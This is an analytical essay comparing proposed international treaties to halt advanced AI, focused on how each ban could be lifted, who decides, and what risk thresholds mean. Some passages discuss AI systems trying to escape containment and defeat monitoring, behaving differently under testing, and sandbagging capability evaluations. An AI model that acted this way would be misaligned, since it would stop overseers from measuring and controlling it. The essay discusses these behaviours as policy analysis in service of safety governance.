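Unlike Bilge and Miotti, Scholefield and colleagues reject special status for an international laboratory. A joint project would have to satisfy the same auditors as a company.

### What it would take to show a risk of 0.002% a year

When the Existential Risk Observatory launched the idea in 2024, it suggested that general-purpose AI could continue if, for example, its developer showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000. The organisation described this as the safety threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors.

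The 2025 paper omits the figure and refers only to "quantified levels" of risk. For reactors, it cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation, or 0.01% a year, which is five times higher than the Observatory's example. Serious core damage may also kill no one outside the plant, whereas the treaty's supporters fear that losing control of AI could end in human extinction. Reactor safety offers a method for reasoning about small risks, but it cannot determine how much AI risk is acceptable.

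A risk limit for each model would not cap the total risk. If 100 models each carried an independent risk of 0.002% a year, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 0.2% a year, and nearly 10% over fifty years.

Even if governments settled on a yearly limit of 0.002%, or one in 50,000, for each system, compliance would be hard to show. The most direct evidence would be a safe operating record, and a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below the limit. It could accumulate those years by running 100,000 copies of a model for eighteen months, but the copies would share the same weights and probably the same hidden faults, so they would not be independent trials. The developer would also have to run the model before it had permission to do so.

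Nuclear engineers divide an accident into steps, estimate how often each step occurs and multiply the estimates, rather than waiting thousands of years to observe the accident rate. An AI developer could attempt the same calculation. It might estimate a 1% chance that its system would try to escape in a given year, a 1% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt and a 1% chance that the last barrier would then fail. The product is one in a million per year, well under the limit.

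This calculation is valid only if the steps are independent. A system clever enough to fool the monitors might also be good at getting past the last barrier. If it got past that barrier half the time instead of 1% of the time, the overall probability would be one in 20,000, two and a half times the limit. Engineers have maintenance records for pumps and valves, and they look for shared causes that could disable several at once. Nobody has comparable records of superintelligent systems trying to escape, so even the three 1% figures would be guesses.

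The developer's argument might also be wrong. If the regulator saw a 1% chance that it contained a serious mistake, and put the risk of losing control in that case at 1% a year, this possibility alone would add 0.01% a year to the total risk. To stay within the limit, the regulator would have to be at least 99.8% sure that the whole argument was sound. At present I would not expect a careful institute to be that confident about a system more capable than any before it.

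The least demanding answer from the treaty's supporters is that auditors would rarely face a system that had never run, because they would examine partly trained versions and could stop the training early. This helps if abilities grow gradually, but less if a model gains a dangerous ability between two audits or behaves differently when it can tell that people are testing it.

Another answer is the safety case, a structured argument in which a developer identifies hazards and shows that the remaining risk is below the regulator's limit. Scholefield and colleagues cite work by Marie Buhl and others, who expect early safety cases to rest on evaluations showing that a system lacks a dangerous ability. The UK institute has published a template of this kind for cyberattacks. A very low risk estimate is believable for a weak model, since a system that cannot plan an escape is unlikely to carry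 one out. This argument fails once a model acquires the ability, which is also when the treaty is supposed to take effect. For such systems, Buhl and others look to mathematical models and formal proofs, which do not yet exist for large AI systems.

The Observatory's more general reply is that somebody has to decide how close is too close, and that public institutes with experience of testing models are better placed to do so than the companies. That is a fair case for choosing the institutes, but they would still need evidence on which to base the decision. The Observatory has acknowledged that others would have to work out the crucial question of when to pause.

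If institutes took the figure literally, it would work as a ban on powerful general-purpose systems until safety research had advanced a long way. Some supporters might accept that. But under the 2025 paper, institutes "may" require safety cases and don't have to, so an institute could approve a model on test results alone.

### Separating the scientists from the politicians

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, institutes would decide both how dangerous a model is and how much danger is acceptable. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), proposes giving each decision to a different body.

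A framework convention is a treaty that sets common aims and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements, called protocols. The proposed convention would create little more than a conference of its members. A Protocol on AI Safety would contain the restrictions, and a core group of states could adopt it first. A government could therefore join the convention without accepting any ban.

The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers of risk to global public safety. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules. Those with manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could grant under global standards. Only an international joint laboratory could build and run systems in the third, "tolerable" tier. Nobody could develop systems in the fourth tier, where the risk is unacceptable, until adequate safety and control mechanisms had reduced it to a tolerable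 level.

Five bodies would run this arrangement, and each would have some part in a decision to lift a ban.

| Body | Its part in lifting a ban |
|---|---|
| Council | Sets the risk levels that divide the tiers, amends the protocol and authorises the laboratory's most powerful systems |
| Commission | Assesses the risk of each type of system, updates the assessments and advises the council and the agency |
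| Agency | Recommends which powerful systems the laboratory may build and writes the licensing standards for companies |
| Laboratory | Builds the systems that the council authorises and sends the council its own recommendations |
| Adjudicator | Hears disputes between states and reports its findings to the council |

A type of system could leave the fourth tier if the commission lowered its estimate of the risk or the council raised the threshold. Suppose the council had set the threshold at a one-in-10,000 chance of global catastrophe a year, the figure that Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention as typical for core damage in nuclear plants, and the commission had put a certain type of system at one in 2,000. If researchers found a better method of control, the commission might revise its estimate to one in 20,000, and the system would fall below the threshold. The system would also fall below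 it if the council raised the threshold to one in 1,000.

The division of labour would make it harder to disguise a political decision as a scientific one. A government that wanted the system for economic or military reasons would have to persuade the council to openly accept a higher risk. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a single finding that the risk was "acceptable" could result from better evidence, greater tolerance for danger or pressure from a ministry, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

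It would also give the builder less authority. The laboratory would need a recommendation from the agency and an authorisation from the council, and the expected global benefits would have to justify the project. MAGIC's researchers and Miotti's agency could both proceed on their own judgment, whereas this laboratory could make recommendations but not decisions about its own safety.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the council could overrule the commission, which the paper leaves unclear. It gives the commission the task of assessing risk levels, which suggests that a system's tier would follow directly from the assessment, but it also describes the commission as an adviser whose recommendations the council would "consider". If the assessments were binding, scientists could end a ban by revising an estimate, without any vote by governments. If they were only advice, the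 council could treat a system as tolerable when its scientists disagreed. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has only an advisory role.

To handle scientific disagreement, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that scientists produce a reasonable range of risk estimates and that regulators use the most conservative one. If three teams put the yearly risk at one in a million, one in 50,000 and one in 2,000, regulators would use one in 2,000. This would give the most worried team something close to a veto, much as consensus gives one to the most reluctant state. One of the paper's reasons for the rule is that it would give developers a strong incentive to fund better methods of measuring risk.

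The word "reasonable" is the weak point, because a majority that wanted to lift a ban could leave the one-in-2,000 estimate out of the range by calling its assumptions too pessimistic. Whoever appointed the commissioners would influence that choice, and the paper does not propose how to appoint them. A commission of government nominees might split along the same lines as the council.

The protocol also doesn't specify the council's membership or voting rule. Its principles call for "a legitimate and globally representative process" for any decision about risks to all of humanity, and the paper suggests that the council could hold deliberative assemblies. But a representative council could decide by simple majority or by consensus, and the ban's prospects would differ greatly between the two. The founding core group would presumably write these rules, and countries that joined later would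 inherit them.

One of the possible obligations contains another way around the fourth tier. States would promise not to allow any AI system that poses an unacceptable risk "unless authorized to do so by the international community", but the paper does not identify the body that would act for the international community. If it is the council, the council could approve a system that remained in the fourth tier, with no new safety mechanism and no change to the threshold. A final text would need to delete the exception or specify who could authorize a system and on what grounds.

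Unlike MAGIC, the protocol gives companies a way to return to a forbidden kind of system. The commission would first have to find its risk tolerable, and the joint laboratory could then build it. If further research made the risk manageable, the agency could set licensing standards and private developers could apply. Building the system at the laboratory first also makes a mistake easier to correct. If the commission raised its risk estimate again while only the laboratory had the system, the council could withdraw its authorisation from that one facility. Once licensed companies had copies, the council would have to rely on many national authorities, and a leak from any one company could make the system impossible to recall.

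Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave open the questions on which the whole arrangement would depend. They ask how much assurance of safety the world should require before potentially catastrophic work continues, how anyone could measure it, who should do the measuring, and whether such assurance is technically possible for a technology without precedent. Separate organs could keep a weak answer from being mistaken for a strong one, provided the commission was willing to report that it did not know.

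A state that believed the council had lifted a ban without good evidence could take its complaint to the adjudicator. The adjudicator would apply existing international law and any legal frameworks the council had adopted. It would send its findings and recommended remedies to the council.

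## ControlAI's A Narrow Path

In October 2024 ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti, Tolga Bilge and others to keep AI from causing human extinction. Most of the drafts discussed so far leave open how long a ban should last, but *A Narrow Path* seeks a response that would solve the problem "for at least 20 years". It wants governments to agree on that response together, because it sees dangers in one country imposing it on the rest. Letting a single government announce an exit would fit badly with that aim.

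### Three phases

The authors address their proposals to policymakers and sort them into three phases.

- Phase 0, Safety, covers the institutions, laws and policies that countries would adopt immediately to prevent the development of AI that nobody can control.
- Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions, so that rivalry between states or a rogue project does not bring the controls down.
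- Phase 2, Flourishing, is the period in which scientists would lay the foundations for "transformative AI under human control".

Phase 0 would rest on national laws, which governments could repeal or weaken without anyone having to show that AI has become safe. In Britain, a simple majority in Parliament can repeal any statute, and a 20-year ban would have to survive at least three general elections. In the United States, repeal normally needs both houses of Congress and the president, which is harder, but five presidential elections would fall within the 20 years. A president could also weaken the ban by appointing a lenient regulator.

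Phase 1 would make repeal harder, because a government that had promised other states to keep the ban would break a treaty if it repealed the law without withdrawing first. *A Narrow Path* aims for an oversight system "that does not collapse over time". Its summary defines the Phase 1 institutions by this purpose and does not list members or voting rules. Those rules would matter a great deal, because rules that make a treaty hard to weaken often make it hard to adjust. A consensus requirement, for example, would make it harder for one government to end the ban too early, but also harder to end the ban after evidence showed it was no longer needed.

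*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares *A Narrow Path* with several other plans, including *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues. In that strategy, states threaten to sabotage one another's destabilising AI projects. The arrangement ends without a vote as soon as one state stops believing the threats. Miotti and his co-authors would replace the threats with institutions, which need rules for reversing their decisions.

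### What the 20 years are

The summary of *A Narrow Path* uses the 20-year figure in two ways. The stated aim includes the words "at least", which make 20 years a minimum. The description of Phase 0 forecasts that its measures, if governments carry them out correctly, "should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years". Neither sentence makes the rules lapse in the twentieth year, so the figure is best understood as a planning target for governments to build controls strong enough to hold for 20 years, and longer if necessary.

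Shorter accounts of the plan omit this distinction. *Technical Requirements* describes a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades, and other readers have called Phase 0 a 20-year moratorium. A diplomat relying on either description could easily write a fixed term into a treaty. Under a consensus rule, one state could then end the ban by refusing to renew it, regardless of what researchers had learned by then.

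A Narrow Path sets a target of twenty years without superintelligence, which is different from a law with a twenty-year term. The plan would fail if a secret project built a superintelligence in year fifteen, even if every law were still in force. If governments repealed their laws in year twelve, the target could still be met by luck, provided nobody managed to build one by year twenty.

The 20-year target is demanding. If the controls had a constant 1% chance of failing each year, they would have about an 82% chance of lasting 20 years. Raising that to 90% would require a yearly risk of about 0.5%, and even then the chance of lasting 40 years would be only 81%. Each extra year of the ban is another year in which it might fail, which counts against treating "at least" as an invitation to wait indefinitely. Supporters of a long ban could answer that a 0.5% yearly chance of somebody evading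 the controls is small compared with the risk of ending the ban and letting everybody build.

Government chip policy during the ban would also affect how safely it could end. *Technical Requirements* cites projections that the world's stock of AI-relevant compute will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Even if chip production stopped in 2030, a developer released from the ban in the 2040s could draw on a hundred times the hardware of 2025. Lifting the prohibition all at once would allow a sudden jump to systems far larger than anyone had studied. Raising the limit in stages would give regulators a chance to stop, but only if the rules also let them lower it again.

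### Four conditions on AI systems

The plan's policies aim to satisfy four safety conditions. A critique written the week the plan appeared (starship006, 2024) lists them as follows.

1. No AIs improve other AIs.
2. No AI is capable of breaking out of its environment.
3. No AI is "unbounded".
4. AI systems stay limited in general intelligence, so that they cannot reach superhuman level at general tasks.

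In its later campaign papers, ControlAI describes an unbounded system as one without a safety case showing that it will not use the capabilities of concern.

A developer can escape the ban on unbounded AI by producing a convincing safety case. Whoever judges safety cases can therefore permit a system without any government changing the law. The limit on general intelligence has no such exception, so a government that wanted to permit a more general system would have to raise the limit.

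Setting or moving a limit on general intelligence requires a way to measure it. Regulators can measure training compute, but *A Narrow Path* places the creation of a science of intelligence in Phase 2. Phase 0 would therefore have to rely on substitute measures for its fourth condition during the years when the ban mattered most. Whoever chose a substitute, and could later replace it, would have some power to loosen the ban without amending it.

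### Why the plan bars AIs from improving AIs

The rule against AIs improving AIs affects how long a ban can last. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 3.5 billion over 20 years. To keep a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP equally strict, regulators would have to lower it to about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in about a third of a second. No inspector could enforce a limit that low.

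The trend is unlikely to hold for two decades, and a ban would itself slow it. But the calculation shows that a long compute ban depends on slowing research as well as limiting hardware. AI systems that design better training methods would weaken the limit faster.

One early reader of the plan doubted that it would slow improvements in algorithms enough. He thought its main weakness was that governments cannot easily block these improvements by regulating and monitoring large data centres. The rule against AIs improving AIs would help, but people could still find better algorithms. On this view, the ban might fail before Phase 2 had produced anything, leaving governments unable to refuse an exit.

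The critic starship006 objected to the rule from the opposite side, arguing that the safety conditions were fairly burdensome and that enforcing them would probably be unpopular. A commenter in an online discussion argued that the rule would stop few additional dangers, or stop them ineffectively, and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. He preferred a version with a lower "safety tax" (the useful AI given up for safety), built on the other three conditions and on policies that respond to problems as they arise.

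ControlAI replied that it had already narrowed the rule to what it called found systems, which engineers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. Most ordinary software would therefore fall outside the rule with little difficulty. A company could still use a human-written script to schedule its training runs or look for errors in its data.

The commenter was not reassured and still found the rule fairly onerous. Engineers train ChatGPT by gradient descent, an optimisation method that adjusts a model's weights step by step, so he thought the definition would catch nearly every useful AI system. He seems right about the definition, and ControlAI seems right that a great deal of other software would be exempt. The rule would leave most programs alone but forbid companies to use their most valuable ones for AI development.

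A costly ban gives people a reason to seek its repeal, and legislators can respond to them long before anyone has met a scientific condition for ending it. Regulators under the same pressure might instead reinterpret "found systems", for example by deciding that a model which suggests code to a human engineer is not improving an AI. The ban would then remain law while the research it was supposed to slow continued.

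### From Phase 1 to Phase 2

*A Narrow Path* says humanity can concentrate on the science in Phase 2, with "the development of rogue superintelligence prevented and a stable international system in place." Phase 2 therefore begins when both conditions are met, rather than on a set date. The summary does not name a body that would declare either condition met.

Both facts are hard to observe. The absence of superintelligence could mean that the controls are working, that the technology is harder to build than expected, or that a secret project is still two years from success. An agreement signed last year has not existed long enough for anyone to know whether it is stable. A cautious government could always ask for a few more years of evidence, while an impatient one could cite the treaty's signature and declare Phase 2 open the same day.

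Neither fact concerns the safety of AI, so Phase 2 could begin with control methods no better than today's, as long as the international arrangements were sound. That makes sense if Phase 2 is only a period of research, but it would be dangerous if governments took the start of a phase named "Flourishing" as permission to build.

States outside the treaty could also delay the sequence. Gideon Daniel Giftson T examined the plan's policies in a June 2025 contest run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. He concluded that states needed more incentives to sign, and a reviewer agreed, according to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* page, which reproduces his entry. If too few states joined, there would be no stable international system and Phase 2 could not properly begin. A government that wanted the ban to become permanent could therefore stay out to prevent Phase 2, while one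 that wanted the benefits of safe AI would have a reason to join and help stabilise the system.

The 20-year target adds some time pressure. If countries took twelve years to build stable institutions, eight years would remain to develop a science that does not yet exist, unless the controls lasted beyond the target. Researchers would presumably start earlier, because *A Narrow Path* says only that humanity can "focus" on the foundations in Phase 2 and does not forbid the work before then.

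### What Phase 2 would have to deliver

Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path* names two scientific goals, "a robust science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement) and safe-by-design engineering. It also calls for "other foundations for transformative AI under human control". The plan presents these as things to build, not as tests for ending the ban, but they are its nearest equivalent to conditions for lifting it.

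Because the last item leaves the list open, opponents of lifting the ban could always argue that another foundation was missing, while supporters could argue that the two named goals were enough. The word "robust" leaves similar room for dispute, since it sets no standard for judging a theory of intelligence.

A good measure of intelligence would let regulators limit the capability they fear directly, instead of by counting FLOPs. It would also give the people doing the measuring some control over which systems the ban allows. Suppose researchers had a scale on which 100 marked the best human performance at general tasks, and the law banned anything above it. If their measurements could be wrong by 15 points, a careful regulator would refuse any system that scored more than 85. If they later cut the error to 3 points, the same regulator could approve a system that scored 97. Stronger systems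 would become legal without any change in the law or in the regulator's caution.

Giftson's entry, as its reviewer noted, pointed out that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could, would undermine such a scale. Most measurement errors can fall on either side of the true value, but sandbagging always makes the system look weaker, which pushes the regulator towards approval. A science of intelligence would have to explain a model's abilities from its internal workings, because a score based only on its answers would be least reliable for the systems that most needed testing.

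Safe-by-design engineering would provide a different kind of evidence, because engineers would choose a structure that rules out a particular failure instead of building a system and then testing for that failure. A program that can output only legal chess moves cannot send an email, however capable it is, and an inspector can confirm this from the design without running it. If engineers could do the same for transformative AI, a regulator could judge a system that had never operated. But general systems are useful because people can ask them to do almost anything, so restricting their outputs this tightly would remove most of their value. Phase 2 would need a method that avoids this loss.

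Giftson suggested a more modest test. He proposed a moratorium on general AI until the existing tools for analysing it "can catch up", and he accepted that even this would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. His condition has a practical advantage, because if nobody builds larger models during the freeze, the tools only have to explain the models that already exist. Once developers resumed, however, they would soon have models that the tools had never been tried on. A declaration that the tools had caught up would therefore apply only to the earlier models, and regulators might need another freeze.

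It is also unclear whether meeting these goals would end the prohibition. Phase 0 is meant to prevent superintelligence, and Phase 2 is meant to prepare for transformative AI. If transformative AI means systems that change the economy but stay below superintelligence, Phase 2 could succeed with the ban still in place. If it includes superintelligence under human control, somebody would have to lift the ban before the plan could reach its goal. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti described the plan as a way for humanity to survive superintelligence and thrive, which fits either interpretation.

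The summary also leaves open who would judge the science, since the only actor it names in Phase 2 is "humanity". Miotti had been slightly more specific a year earlier, when he presented his compute-cap treaty and wrote that a body like MAGIC could restrict the most powerful systems "until experts and policymakers are confident" that people could develop them safely. That gives two groups a say but offers no way to proceed if only one of them is confident.

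### GUARD and its possible customers

Like MAGIC, the plan's joint laboratory, GUARD, combines an international project with a ban on competitors. If GUARD were the only place where researchers could legally build advanced systems, the people judging Phase 2 would rely on its account of its own experiments, just as MAGIC's members would rely on MAGIC's.

A commenter on the plan suggested that GUARD raise money as companies do, by selling shares and model subscriptions. He thought this would win over industry, make GUARD more productive and shorten the dangerous period of the arms race.

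The suggestion might make the ban easier to introduce, but it would make the ban harder to end. Shareholders would gain whenever GUARD released a more capable model, so they would want "safe" to be interpreted loosely. They would also profit from the monopoly and might oppose letting anyone else back in. GUARD could press for looser limits on itself and continued prohibition for others, and both positions would look like judgements about safety. Forethought's plan deals with part of this by letting companies invest without a vote, but a laboratory that needed the income to pay its staff would still face the same financial pressure.

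### The campaign papers

ControlAI has since turned from the plan to a campaign for national laws. *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks citizens and organisations to make the case to their own lawmakers and officials. Individual countries would adopt the rules first and then build support for an international treaty. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of ControlAI's design note, the campaign applies the principles of *A Narrow Path* "to prevent the development of superintelligence and keep humanity in control". This statement of the aim no longer includes the 20 years. Without the figure, a legislator is less likely to mistake a planning target for an expiry date, but also has less reason to think of the ban as temporary.

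ControlAI's briefs for legislators carry over the rules on unbounded systems, on breakout and on AIs improving AIs. They also give named bodies part of the power to loosen restrictions. In the version written for any country, ControlAI proposes an AI Safety Board that would define the main regulatory thresholds and the capabilities that require a licence. It says the regulator should be flexible enough to adapt to future developments and risks. The power to define a threshold includes raising and lowering it, and unless a law added a stricter procedure for raising thresholds, the board could do either with the same vote.

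The British version calls this body the AI Security Board and gives it the power to order the shutdown of models or applications. According to ControlAI, a new Scientific Advisory Group would provide expert advice on emerging capabilities. This separates advice from decision-making, much as the Framework Convention separates its commission from its council. The US version works through the country's AI safety institute, AISI, which ControlAI says would monitor powerful models through licensing and keep the president fully informed of their capabilities and national security implications. A president might respond to that information by speeding up AI development as easily as by stopping it.

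The shutdown power addresses a reader's objection to the 2024 plan, under which a computing provider or AI developer could be called upon to shut down a model in an emergency. He worried that companies would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them money. He wanted the regulator to control the shutdown, with companies free to sue for damages if it acted needlessly, and then noticed that the plan's proposed hardware controls might eventually allow this. The British brief gives the board the decision, but unless the board can also cut off the chips, it still depends on the company to obey. This dependence would matter most after a mistaken licence, because the company operating the model would have the strongest reason to doubt the danger.

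Small differences in wording would affect what counts as safe enough. In the general brief, an AI system must not "be able to" escape its designated environment, while the British and American versions require only that it must not escape. Under the general version, a developer would have to show that escape was impossible. Under the others, a system that could escape but never had would arguably comply. In 2026, Miotti warned in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could find and exploit critical security flaws in every major operating system. A regulator applying the general brief might reasonably doubt that such a model was unable to leave its software container, but the model would break the British and American rule only once it had left.

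All three versions also end the breakout rule with the qualification "if the regulator deems the degree or scope unsafe by design". This may apply only to access that somebody has authorised, or to escape as well. If it covers escape, even an escape would be unlawful only when the regulator judged it unsafe, and a ban written as an absolute rule would become discretionary. The rule on AIs improving AIs is similarly ambiguous. It applies "particularly" to systems that humans did not write directly, whereas the authors had told their critic in 2024 that it applied only to those. Taken literally, the campaign wording is broader, but a regulator could also use "particularly" to decide which cases deserved attention.

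Because national laws would come first, each country that adopted the campaign's rules would make these judgements separately. If the British board refused a licence and the American institute granted one, a developer could train the model in the United States, so the effective global limit would be the loosest set by any well-equipped country. A later treaty could prevent this by setting a common minimum that governments could tighten but not loosen. In practice, the exit procedure would then be the vote needed to change that minimum, and the governments negotiating it would include those whose companies had already received licences.

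## The MIRI draft agreement on premature superintelligence

ControlAI's campaign would start with national regulators and build towards a treaty, whereas Scher and colleagues start with the treaty. Their November 2025 draft has fifteen articles on chips, training, research, inspections and the use of force, with notes explaining most of the choices. It sets out who decides what more fully than any of the other bans discussed so far, except for how the ban would end.

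### Two governments and a technical body

Countries that join form a coalition with two organs. The Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and amends the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, with divisions that track chips, check what data centres use them for, review new models and decide which research to restrict. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once.

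The Council decides by consensus, so its decisions fail unless both the United States and China agree. The technical body makes its own decisions, which stand unless one of the two governments vetoes them. Either government can therefore stop a change under both rules, but inaction by one blocks only a Council decision.

The articles are inconsistent about how the FLOP limits can be changed. Under Article III the technical body can "propose" changes, while under Article IV it "may modify" the thresholds. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of the agreement from May 2026, describes the technical body as updating thresholds subject to a veto, which favours the second reading. The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so if a government were still undecided after six months, developers would not know whether they could rely on the new limit.

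Countries other than the United States and China can speak but have little power. The Council may invite selected governments to its sessions, where they can see sensitive information and join the debate but not vote. Each party also sends a representative to the division that decides which research is permitted, controlled or banned, but the United States and China can veto that division's decisions too.

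The Director-General has more influence over loosening the ban than an administrator normally would, because the Director-General alone judges whether an activity is safe enough for an exemption. Both governments must agree on the appointment and presumably on any recall. The draft does not provide for a deputy, so if the governments could not agree on a successor, the post might stay empty, delaying exemptions.

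### Lifting conditions outside the articles

The drafters intend the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. In their description of the plan, well before the first article, they suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- an alignment field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
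- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution

World leaders might add others, such as progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. The drafters call the exact details "open to debate".

The articles contain none of these conditions, and Article I forbids the parties from developing superintelligence "by any means". The only hint that the ban might end is in the preamble, where the parties affirm the need to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions". A preamble can help lawyers interpret a treaty, but this one gives nobody the power to declare that conditions have changed.

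The draft agreement gives nobody the job of certifying that superintelligence has become safe to build, though it provides for certification for other purposes. The technical body coordinates certification that owners have destroyed discarded chips. The coalition can certify that a rogue AI project has stopped, and any state attacking the project must then stop its attack. Council members help to certify that a departing country can no longer build dangerous systems.

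In practice, the two governments would have to use their power to amend the agreement to lift the ban. Under Article XIV, the Council may revise the agreement only "as necessary to ensure its purposes are achieved", and the main purpose is to prevent superintelligence. Opponents of lifting the ban could argue that an amendment permitting superintelligence would defeat that purpose. Supporters would reply that the parties only wanted to prevent it under present conditions, and could point to the word "premature" in the title. If the opponents won, the coalition would have to rely on the general rule that a treaty ends when all its parties consent, so any single member state could keep the ban in place.

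Somebody would also have to make the conditions precise enough to apply. "Years-long" could mean three years or thirty, and a consensus among alignment researchers might differ from one among governments. The track record is a harder problem, because the drafters expect the toughest alignment challenges to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Researchers could build an excellent record on models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP and still know little about the systems the ban is meant to prevent.

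The monitored global project raises a similar difficulty. It is supposed to exist before the ban ends, but Article I would forbid it to work on superintelligence until then. Inspectors could learn something useful by checking whether its managers obeyed their own stopping rules with weaker systems, but they could not observe its work on superintelligence before the ban ended.

The drafters also sketch a hypothetical scenario in which the agreement develops through six stages. In stage five, "the world" directs its capacity towards solving the problems of superintelligence, and in stage six it carries out the solutions. The scenario includes no council or vote to decide when to move from stage five to stage six. When they announced the paper, Scher and colleagues wrote that the halt should continue until development could proceed safely, possibly for decades, but again did not specify who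 would decide when that point had been reached.

The MIRI paper describes another possible reason for ending the agreement, unrelated to safety. If a covert project seemed close to superintelligence, leaders might weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The ban would end because it was failing if they chose to build, perhaps with none of the four conditions met. If the articles included those conditions, governments that did this would at least have to admit they were setting them aside.

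### A request to train at 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose Japan has joined the coalition without a Council seat, and a Japanese company wants to train a general-purpose model with 10²⁵ FLOP. That is ten times the limit for new models, the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The run would not have been unusual before the ban. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Under MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s would complete the run in about 12 days.

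The company could legally keep using one of those older models and train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP. If it trained the new one without permission, it would be presumed under Article II to be trying to create superintelligence, and other states could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force. To train the new model legally, the company therefore needs one of three changes.

The narrowest exit is an exemption under Article IV. The technical body may grant exemptions for a few named purposes, such as testing models for safety, driverless cars and medicine, and for anything else "deemed safe by the Director-General". A general-purpose model fits none of the named purposes but could be exempted under the last phrase. The draft sets no standard of evidence for the Director-General's judgement and does not require a second opinion or published reasons.

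The technical body could instead raise the Strict Threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for everyone. Under Article XIII, its tests of models trained legally inform such changes. Those tests would show what models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could do, so the technical body would have to extrapolate to runs ten times larger.

Japan could also recommend an amendment through the Director-General. The Council must consider the recommendation but need not adopt it. If the two governments favored the amendment, they would send the text to every party with an explanation, and it would take effect once the two governments reached consensus. Article XIV has no waiting period and gives the other parties no vote.

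| Route | Who starts it | Who can stop it | Who has no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carve-out | Technical body, once the Director-General deems the activity safe | The United States or China, by veto | Japan and all other parties |
| Higher threshold | Technical body, through the Director-General | The United States or China, by veto | Japan and all other parties |
| Amendment | Executive Council, perhaps on Japan's recommendation | The United States or China, by withholding agreement | Japan and all other parties, which receive the text and the reasons |

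A training run might still be blocked after a higher Strict Threshold or a carve-out is approved. Any run above 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility, and it may use only techniques on the technical body's whitelist. Raising the Strict Threshold would leave both rules in place. A carve-out probably would too, although the company could argue that "CTB oversight", meaning oversight by the technical body, replaces the inspectors. A government that had not blocked the higher limit could therefore still stop the run by telling its inspector not to sign.

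The draft also appears to contain an accidental fourth route. A party that discovers an illegal training run must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The clause does not mention safety or restrict approval to runs that only slightly exceeded the limit. A developer who started a run without permission might therefore be allowed to finish it, unless one of the two governments objected.

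None of these routes makes superintelligence legal. Article I prohibits any AI capable of destroying humanity, even a perfectly obedient one. A carve-out or a higher threshold changes the compute rules but not Article I.

### Reviews and withdrawal

Because Article XV sets no end date, the ban continues if the United States and China reach no agreement. The Council must call a review conference every three years and invite all the parties. The conference would assess whether the agreement was working as intended, but it could not end the ban or change a threshold. By contrast, the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide in 1995 how long that treaty would last, and they extended it indefinitely. Under the MIRI draft, even if 150 governments urged the Council to lift the ban, neither the United States nor China would have to vote on it.

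A party that wants to leave decides for itself whether it meets the "supreme interests" test. The draft takes this test from the Chemical Weapons Convention but extends the notice period from 90 days to 12 months, to give the other members time to remove the departing country's ability to build dangerous AI.

During that year, the country must give up every chip cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. It can transfer them to Council-approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. Under the draft, chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better count as advanced, so the country would also lose the ability to make many chips unrelated to AI. After it left, its requests to buy AI chips from members would face a presumption of denial.

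A former member also remains subject to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Any party may take them against any country on credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence. A party should try sanctions and similar measures first, except in emergencies, and must publish its reasons for acting and the conditions under which it will stop. A government that left the MIRI agreement would still face the ban, with less hardware than it had as a member, whereas Miotti's treaty would let a government leave and then train whatever it liked.

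These rules would work best against countries that the two Council members could coerce. The drafters concede that sanctions did not make North Korea abandon its nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is hard to see who would make the United States or China hand over its data centres. The drafters mention stronger barriers, such as kill switches that each government could use on the other's chips, but leave them out of the articles.

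If the United States withdrew before any other country had joined the Council, China would be its only member and could meet the consensus rule alone. It would then have the formal power to raise the thresholds or amend the agreement for all the remaining parties, though many of them would probably withdraw too.

### What consensus protects against

The drafters argue that the consensus rule makes their agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". This is true when the pressure falls on one government. If a recession led an American president to seek a looser limit, China could refuse for as long as that president stayed in office, and the United States could block China in the same way.

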